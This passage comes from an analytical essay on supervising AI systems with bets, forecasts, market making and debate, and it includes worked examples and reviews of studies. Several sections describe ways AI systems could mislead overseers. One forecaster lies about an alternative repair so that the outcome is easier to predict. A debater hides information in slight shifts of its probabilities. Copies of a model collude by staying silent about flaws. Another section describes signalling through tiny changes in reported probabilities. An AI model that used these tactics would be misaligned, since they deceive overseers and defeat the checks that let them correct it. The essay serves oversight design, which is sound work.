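The summer difference of 0.26 points per question is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), and the improvement since spring isn't statistically significant either. These contests can miss small differences because they use few questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals answered only 99 in spring. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. Including more bots made the team much worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

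AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. An AI system from the forecasting start-up Preseen had come third in the spring contest. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, considers such contests closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

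A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim and says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it concedes that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

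Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the forecasters can see an earlier market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether they improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than it, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters and a system from the company Cassi came closest. Always answering 0.5 scores 50, and a perfect forecast scores 100. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

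A person who already knows the market price therefore has less to learn from most AI forecasts than the claims of parity suggest. But a forecast can be less accurate than the price and still contain useful information. Suppose the price is 0.5, an AI system's forecast is 0.9 and the true frequency in such cases is 0.65. The price is closer to the truth, yet the AI system would make an average of 0.15 per ticket by buying. A person who started at 0.5 could become more accurate by moving part of the way towards 0.9.

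Much of the AI systems' strength seems to come from research. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without letting them search for information. On recent events, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), compared with about 0.216 for always giving the average frequency of "yes". The newer Claude models were no better than the older ones. All six models were released by early 2026, so later ones may do better, but the result suggests that a bot's bet often reflects what it has found rather than unusual insight. If so, a person could learn more by asking for its sources.

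*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026) concludes from results such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. This seems fair for the best systems, although the Metaculus professionals remained narrowly ahead as a team. Alexander is less sure how well the systems handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Success at forecasting public events is also weak evidence of how well A can review code.

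### Trading with real money

The results with real money are less consistent. In the trial that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe, the general models all lost at least 16 percent on the prediction market Kalshi, but start-ups report much better results from specialised systems they have built. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, relays two such claims from July. One founder said that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said that theirs was beating the stock market by 25 percent with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction.

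Alexander believes both founders, but their companies reported these results themselves. If the prices were fair, any strategy would have at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance, or about 1 in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million. Luck would therefore be a poor explanation if someone had chosen the trader in advance, but people hear about winning traders because they won. If a million people tried, up to about 17 could be expected to succeed by luck alone. A complete record of the company's accounts, including any that failed, would help show whether luck explains the result.

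Claims about past performance also need care when no money was at stake. In a backtest, a system "predicts" events that have already happened, so the model may have seen the outcome in its training data, or its search tool may find it.

Even large and genuine profits would not show that a system had better beliefs about the world. It might have made them by reacting to news faster than other traders or by exploiting different prices for the same event.

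### What the lesson costs

The overseer loses an average of 0.25 per ticket if it bets with A at a price of 0.5 instead of the break-even prices of 0.25 and 0.75. A knows the truth half the time and gains 0.5 per ticket when it does. When it guesses, it gains nothing on average. In return, the overseer's probability moves from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75. If the overseer would lose 100 points by accepting flawed code or by rejecting clean code, that change cuts its expected loss from the decision from 50 points to 25.

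The information is therefore worth 25 points, and the overseer gains by betting up to 100 tickets. But the overseer would learn just as much from one ticket, giving up only 0.25 points, if A took a one-ticket bet as seriously as a hundred-ticket bet. According to a commenter on *Bets and updating*, bookmakers similarly let well-informed customers bet small amounts, then use those bets to correct their odds.

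This assumes the overseer knows how often A is informed. An overseer who doesn't know can learn it from settled bets. Suppose the overseer starts out thinking A is as likely to be guessing every time as to know the truth half the time. If A does know half the time, it will take about 23 bets on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of that. With one ticket per bet, the overseer would lose about 6 points in the process. The overseer could learn the same thing without losing any points by recording A's predictions, provided A would make them honestly with nothing at stake.

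The overseer has to lose more to learn what A knows when A has an interest in the overseer's decision. Suppose A's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, and A would gain 40 points if the overseer accepted the change. The overseer lets A choose a side, takes the other at even odds, and accepts the change only if A bets that the code is clean. If A has found a flaw, it expects to win 0.6 times its stake by betting honestly and to lose the same amount by betting that the code is clean. The difference is 1.2 times the stake, so the stake must be just over 33 points to outweigh the 40 that A would gain from acceptance. An honest A would then win an average of 20 points from the overseer on each bet. The overseer still benefits if the information is worth 30 points, as it is here. But if A stood to gain more than 60 points from acceptance, the stake needed to keep it honest would be so large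 that the overseer would lose more on average than the information was worth.

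## Using bets to supervise AI systems

The overseer can still use A's and B's bets to decide what to check when keeping A honest would cost more than A's information is worth. The simplest way is to let both systems bet on every change, then have people check only the changes where the two bet on opposite sides.

### Checking where the systems disagree

By the no-trade theorem, A and B may refuse to bet with each other even when their results differ. The overseer should therefore privately offer each of them a ticket on X at a fixed price and record whether it buys or sells. Suppose each analysis is right 80 percent of the time. If half the changes have flaws, a price of 0.5 works, because a system will buy after a "flaw" result and sell after a "clean" one. If only 5 percent have flaws, a system that gets a "flaw" result still puts the probability of a flaw at only 0.17, so the overseer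 must lower the price to about 0.1.

| The two systems | Changes, if half have flaws | Of these, flawed | Changes, if 5 percent have flaws | Of these, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buy | 340 | 320 | 70 | 32 |
| Take opposite sides | 320 | 160 | 320 | 16 |
| Both sell | 340 | 20 | 610 | 2 |

If half the changes have flaws, the overseer can check the 320 contested ones and follow the systems on the rest, which leaves 40 mistakes. Checking 320 changes at random and following A on the others would leave 136.

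The method does badly when flaws are rare. In that case, only 16 of the 320 contested changes have a flaw, which is no better than a random sample, because one system's bet on "flaw" and the other's bet on "clean" cancel out as evidence. The overseer should start with the 70 changes that both systems bet were flawed, since nearly half of those are.

It also misses every mistake that the systems share. Suppose again that half the changes have flaws, but the correlation between the systems' errors is 0.7. Contested changes fall from 320 to 96, and mistakes among the uncontested ones rise from 40 to 152. An overseer who saw so few disputes might think the reviews were going well. A random check of 50 uncontested changes would help, because it would turn up about 8 mistakes on average, compared with about 3 if the errors were independent.

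### Market making

People may be unable to judge the contested changes even with time to study them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a method that uses AI systems to help with the judging. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), he describes training two models, a predictor and an arguer, on questions that a person will answer:

1. The predictor estimates the probability of "yes" that the person will give at the end.
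2. The arguer writes whatever it expects to move that prediction the most.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

Call the predictor's successive estimates p₁, p₂ and so on, and the person's final probability p*. The predictor's loss for estimate pₜ is

−p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ),

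which is lowest when pₜ equals p*. The arguer's loss is −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, so it does best by causing the largest possible change. After training, the developer discards the arguer and uses the predictor to answer questions.

Suppose the predictor starts with a 0.2 probability that the software change has a flaw. The arguer points to a line that passes a user's input straight to a database, and the predictor moves to 0.7. The arguer then points to a function elsewhere that makes the input safe, and the predictor falls to 0.3. No further argument changes its estimate, and the overseer, after reading both arguments, also estimates 0.3. The predictor's losses for its three estimates are 0.64, 0.95 and 0.61. With enough training, it should learn to estimate 0.3 immediately because it can anticipate both arguments, and the arguer will then have no reward left to earn.

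The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event it bets on. Suppose a ticket costs p, and the trader has a budget of b and can do something that changes the event's probability to p′. It will buy tickets on the event if p′ is higher than p and tickets against it if p′ is lower, so it expects to get back

b × max(p′/p, (1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

At a price of 0.5, a trader with 10 points who can raise the probability to 0.8 buys 20 tickets and expects to get back 16 points. If the price is stable with such traders in the market, it must already reflect everything they could do. In Hubinger's scheme, the event is the person answering "yes", the traders' actions are arguments, and the predictor sets the price.

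A refusal to trade has so far been hard to interpret, but in market making it is the goal. When the arguer can no longer change the prediction, the person's opinion should have held up against every argument the arguer could find.

A stable opinion can still be false. Hubinger accepts that some bad arguments may convince people more than any good one, even after they have heard all the counterarguments. A commenter, Ofer, describes a worse case, in which the arguer's opening message persuades the person to give an extreme answer and read nothing further, so the prediction would be perfectly stable.

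### Paying someone to change your mind

Hubinger's scheme resembles an older one in Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, where you want an expert you don't trust to answer a yes-or-no question. You can verify any evidence the expert shows you, but the expert may leave out inconvenient evidence. Grace suggests paying the expert each time you change your mind within a set period. An expert who left you with the wrong conclusion could have earned one more payment by showing you the rest of the evidence.

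The expert also has to trust you, because you could learn the truth from the evidence and refuse to admit that you had changed your mind. Grace proposes that you commit in advance to act or bet on your official opinion when the period ends.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano concluded that this scheme was untenable, because an expert who plans ahead would split its information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Suppose you start at a probability of 0.5 and pay in proportion to how far your probability moves, with 1 point for a move from 0 to 1. The expert has ten pieces of evidence for a flaw and ten against, and each piece changes the odds by a factor of 4. If the expert shows you all the evidence for a flaw and then all the evidence against, you move from 0.5 to almost 1 and back, and it earns about 1 point. If it alternates between the two, you move between 0.5 and 0.8 twenty times,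 and it earns 6 points. With a limited number of rounds, the expert might never get to the evidence that matters.

This is why Hubinger's arguer must care only about its next step. Such an arguer would present at once everything that pushes in one direction. Hubinger sees this requirement as an advantage because he thinks it is easier to detect whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. He proposes having people estimate, with the predictor's help, the chance that either model is planning ahead, and adding that estimate to the model's loss.

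He also suggests attaching a copy of the arguer to each argument so that the next arguer can question the copy. An arguer that caught its predecessor lying could move the prediction back and earn a large reward, which should discourage lying.

### Objections to market making

Rohin Shah, lead author of the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised the main objections in the discussion below Hubinger's post. He compared market making with debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge only has to decide which argument is better. Under market making, the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone, so the same number of arguments can settle fewer questions.

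Shah's example is adding up a list of numbers when each argument can combine only two. In a debate, a debater with a wrong total must also give a wrong sum for at least one half of the list. The opponent points to that half, and the debater must then give a wrong sum for at least one half of it. With 1,024 numbers, about ten such steps lead to something the judge can check. Market making would need about a thousand arguments, because the person has no reason to trust the arguer's sum for half the list.

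Hubinger replied that arguments could quote the predictor's answers to simpler questions. The person would accept only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because the predictor gives x for one half and y for the other, and x + y = z.

If the predictor is wrong about a list of one number, the arguer can exploit the mistake. If the predictor is right about all lists shorter than n, the only argument available for a list of n numbers leads to the right total. By induction, a predictor that the arguer can't exploit immediately gives the right total for a list of any length. Hubinger thinks the same idea extends to every problem a computer can solve.

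Shah objected that the person would be trusting answers that they can't check, and that two wrong answers could support each other. The arguer could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that claim by citing "8 − 5 = 2". (The equations stand in for ones too long for the person to check.) Hubinger replied that, for anything computable, the person could in theory insist that every claim rest on simpler ones. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice, though he allowed that the problem might not matter much, since all possible arguments would have to fail in the same way. Another commenter thought that correct answers would spread from simple cases to harder ones during training, but that this was less natural on questions with no obvious simpler cases. Whether some code is secure seems to fall in between, because one can review a program function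 by function, but some flaws exist only in how the functions interact.

Shah's remaining objection is that training may never arrive at the truth. Suppose someone tosses 1,000 coins and 600 land heads. Both models can see every coin, but the person can see only the coins the arguer reveals, and counts each of the others as half a head. The arguer reveals ten coins at random. The person's answer is then about 501, so the predictor should say 501. Each revealed coin moves the prediction by about half a head, and the arguer earns a little every time. If the predictor said 600 and never changed its prediction, the arguer would earn nothing, so the arguer has no reason to adopt a strategy that leads the predictor to 600.

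Hubinger answered that an arguer following this random strategy would not be short-sighted in his sense, because it would be taking into account how its own habits had shaped the predictor during training. He wanted an arguer that treats the predictor as fixed and looks for the best next argument. Shah asked how anyone would train such an arguer. Hubinger suggested oversight and training methods that reward only the next step, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work. Shah's question seems harder to answer, because the proposal depends on what training actually produces and not just on what the ideal arguer would do.

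Another problem is that some opinions take a very long time to settle. One commenter asked what the predictor would have output if someone in 1690 had asked it whether liberal democracy was a good idea. People have argued about that for centuries, far longer than any training exercise could last. Hubinger replied that the outcome would depend on how the model generalised, and he guessed that scaling up the methods available when he wrote would produce a deceptive model.

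### Market making between language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version without a human judge. They prompted a model to make a judgement with a probability, and prompted the same model, as the trader, to argue for the largest possible change. The process stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. They then compared the accuracy of the first and last judgements.

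Gho and colleagues ran 16 models on five sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Average accuracy rose by between 6 and 10 percentage points on every set for the Qwen3 models. The average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7 for the GPT models, and from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5 for the Llama 3 models. Medium-sized models tended to benefit most. Qwen3 14B improved by 20 points on questions about justice, while GPT-OSS-120B became slightly less accurate on four of the five sets. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. They also report that market making was up to 8 percent more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting accuracy.

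These gains may have little to do with markets. The model had up to nine more chances to think about each question, and the study has no comparison in which the model reconsidered its answer without a trader. The stopping rule is also loose, since it counts probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 as stable even though the answer has changed from "no" to "yes".

Gho and colleagues did not train the models with Hubinger's losses, so the experiment can't settle Shah's question about where training leads. They acknowledge that they used the same model in both roles and assumed good faith. The results are some evidence that arguments against a middling model's view help it correct itself, but they don't show that a stable answer is true.

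### Measuring how much a protocol rewards the truth

The judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure for comparing market making, debate and ordinary bets. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a judge who believes whatever an AI system says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer to school maths problems more than 90 percent of the time, so this judge would be over 90 percent accurate without supervising the system at all.

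They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. The experimenter runs the protocol twice, telling the system to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of p₁ in the first run and the false answer a probability of p₂ in the second, the difference is

ln p₁ − ln p₂.

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.6, it is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0, so the system gains nothing by telling the truth.

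The same idea works for bets. Suppose A can buy or sell a ticket at 0.5, and an AI judge who is right 83 percent of the time settles the bet. A expects to gain 0.33 by betting on the true side and to lose 0.33 by betting on the false one. But if A can persuade the judge to rule in its favour 70 percent of the time whichever side it takes, it expects to gain 0.2 either way, so the payoff gives it no reason to prefer the true side.

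Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some of which had a calculator, as the arguing systems. They used a version based on the Brier score, which works out as 2 × (p₁ − p₂) and so can't exceed 2:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge answers without hearing any argument | 1.24 |
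| Judge reads one argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Judge questions an adviser who argues for one side (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge did much worse when questioning a one-sided adviser than with no help, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead. The same could happen to an overseer who settles bets by talking to A. The judge did slightly better with debate than without help, but this result is only suggestive because the test used one judge and 100 easy problems.

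The measure also depends on models being able to imitate dishonesty when told to. A system that was dishonest for its own reasons might deceive better. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average, since a single piece of vulnerable code may cause a disaster. They list market making among the proposed protocols but do not test it.

### When a forecast guides the decision

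A system can have reason to forecast honestly about the option the overseer chooses and still have reason to lie about the alternatives. Suppose the overseer is choosing between two repairs for a flaw. The first works with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The overseer asks a system, A, for both probabilities, picks the repair with the higher reported probability, and rewards A with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happens.

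If A is honest, the overseer picks the first repair and A's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If A says that the first repair works only 20 percent of the time, the overseer picks the second. A forecasts that one honestly and expects

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

A gains by steering the overseer to the worse repair, because failure is easier to predict there. Nobody will catch the lie about the first repair, since nobody tries that repair. The numbers in this example come from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike solves this problem for a single forecaster.

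*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solves this problem by using two or more forecasters. Each forecaster's final score is its score under a proper scoring rule minus the average score of the others, so the final scores sum to zero. The overseer takes the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option whose forecast is best.

If A says 0.2 for the first repair and B honestly says 0.5, the overseer uses B's forecast and picks the first repair. A's expected logarithmic score is −0.92 and B's is −0.69, so A loses 0.22 to B. Steering the overseer towards a more predictable option no longer helps A, because it makes B's forecast more accurate too.

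Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the overseer picks the best option and everyone forecasts it honestly. The proof starts from the fact that each forecaster's expected score in equilibrium is zero. It then considers two kinds of lie:

- If a forecaster makes a bad option look better than the best one really is, and the overseer picks it, some other forecaster can be honest about that option without changing the choice. It would then have a positive expected score, so the situation was not an equilibrium.
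- If a forecaster undersells the best option, another can describe it honestly. The overseer picks it, and the honest forecaster again gains.

The overseer may not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts. With two forecasters, averaging the forecasts also works if the overseer maximises expected utility. With three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others, so the result holds only if groups of forecasters can act together.

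None of this fully rewards honesty about the options that the overseer rejects. Hudson's remedy is for the overseer to choose an option on which the forecasts differ whenever there is one. This is a stronger form of checking where the systems disagree, and it makes honesty about every option the only equilibrium. But if one forecaster makes an honest mistake about a terrible option, the overseer may have to take it. Hudson acknowledges that the proof relies heavily on all the forecasters knowing the true probabilities. The main theorem also makes that assumption, so it doesn't directly cover A and B when they have seen different evidence.

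In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, training on zero-sum scores improved the forecasts' accuracy and the overseer's decisions. It also removed manipulative habits the models had already learned, and did so faster than just taking away the reward for them.

### What debate can guarantee

An equilibrium guarantee depends on what each system expects the others to do. Some recent debate protocols offer stronger guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a system, A, defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims and saying which are true. Its opponent, B, can object that the conclusion depends too delicately on the smaller claims, in which case A loses. Otherwise, B picks one of them at random, using calculated weights, and A has to defend it in the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the one small claim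 that remains.

In their example, A's claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and A says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, A must be lying about at least one sixth of the papers. B picks a paper at random from the two thirds that A counts as support, so it has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a lie. If A had said 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one lie would be enough to change the result, so B's chance could be as low as 1 in 50, and B would then object.

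Li and colleagues measure this with a number called fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If it is never more than ρ and there are d rounds, B catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose each claim has 99 parts, ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 small claims. One run of the protocol has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim, so about 190 runs, with one human judgement each, give a 95 percent chance. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers.

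Here is how the protocol compares with earlier ones:

| Protocol | What the debaters need | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | The honest side can win on a very wide range of questions |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2024) | Limited computing power | The honest side can win, but on a narrower range of questions |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Limited computing power and arguments that don't depend delicately on one part | Honesty on average over many questions, if B can adapt its strategy to A's |
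| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | The same as prover-estimator debate | Honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does |

Debate has the strongest theoretical guarantee, because market making has no comparable proof that training will reach the desired result and Hudson's theorem covers only equilibria.

However, it may be least useful for the claim an overseer most wants to confirm, that a program has no flaw. This claim is true only if every part of the program is sound. If A splits the program into 200 parts, a lie about one part is enough to make the claim false, so the sensitivity is 200 and B can object even when the code has no flaw. An honest A would have to find a less sensitive argument, which may not exist. The claim that a particular function has a flaw is much easier to defend, because it can rest on a single part.

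*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them to serve another aim. The paper analyses a version of doubly-efficient debate in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and loses only if one is clearly wrong. By changing each probability slightly, the debater can convey information about an unrelated question without hurting its chance of winning, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes checking for small errors that keep going in the same direction.

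### When bettors protect each other

All these methods assume that A gains by exposing B's mistakes. Suppose the overseer checks only contested changes and settles only those bets, and B always sells, whatever it finds. If A gets a "flaw" result and puts the probability of a flaw at 0.8, it expects to gain 0.3 on every ticket it buys at 0.5. So an agreement to keep quiet is unstable if the systems care only about their own points.

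A common interest can keep both systems silent about a flaw. Suppose each system loses 40 points if the overseer rejects the change. If A buys tickets, the overseer will check the code and reject the change if there is a flaw, so A expects to lose 32 points from the check. A will therefore bet only if it can buy at least 107 tickets. If A cares as much about B's points as about its own, which is plausible for two copies of one model, no number of tickets is enough, because B loses whatever A wins. Hudson's zero-sum scores have the same weakness.

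The overseer can instead give a reward from outside for each flaw that the check confirms. In this example, the reward would have to exceed 80 points, because each of the two systems loses 40 points from a rejection. A reward that large also gives A a stronger reason to plant flaws.

Silence of this kind looks exactly like agreement. If A and B both sell, the overseer sees an uncontested change and moves on. In market making, an arguer that protects the predictor makes the predictions settle early, which looks like success. Peer prediction offers no guarantee against collusion either. Systems that keep quiet leave behind no bets against the truth, unlike the saboteurs in Begin and colleagues' markets.

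Keeping the systems apart may not prevent them from coordinating. Copies can settle on the same policy without communicating, and systems can send messages through their bets. If A believes 0.80 but reports 0.81 as a signal to B, its expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.0001. Rounding the reported probabilities before other systems see them would remove most such signals, but it wouldn't close other channels. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other.

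An overseer can test for mutual protection by planting flaws in code changes and seeing how often A buys tickets on them. The overseer should tell one group of copies of A that the seller was B, and another group that it was an unrelated system with the same record of accuracy. The second group is needed because a rational A should take B's sale as evidence that the code is clean, and so would buy less often even if it weren't protecting B. If A buys tickets on 60 of 100 flawed changes when told that the unrelated system sold them, and on only 30 when told that B did, it is probably protecting B. The test works only if A can't tell that the flaws are planted.
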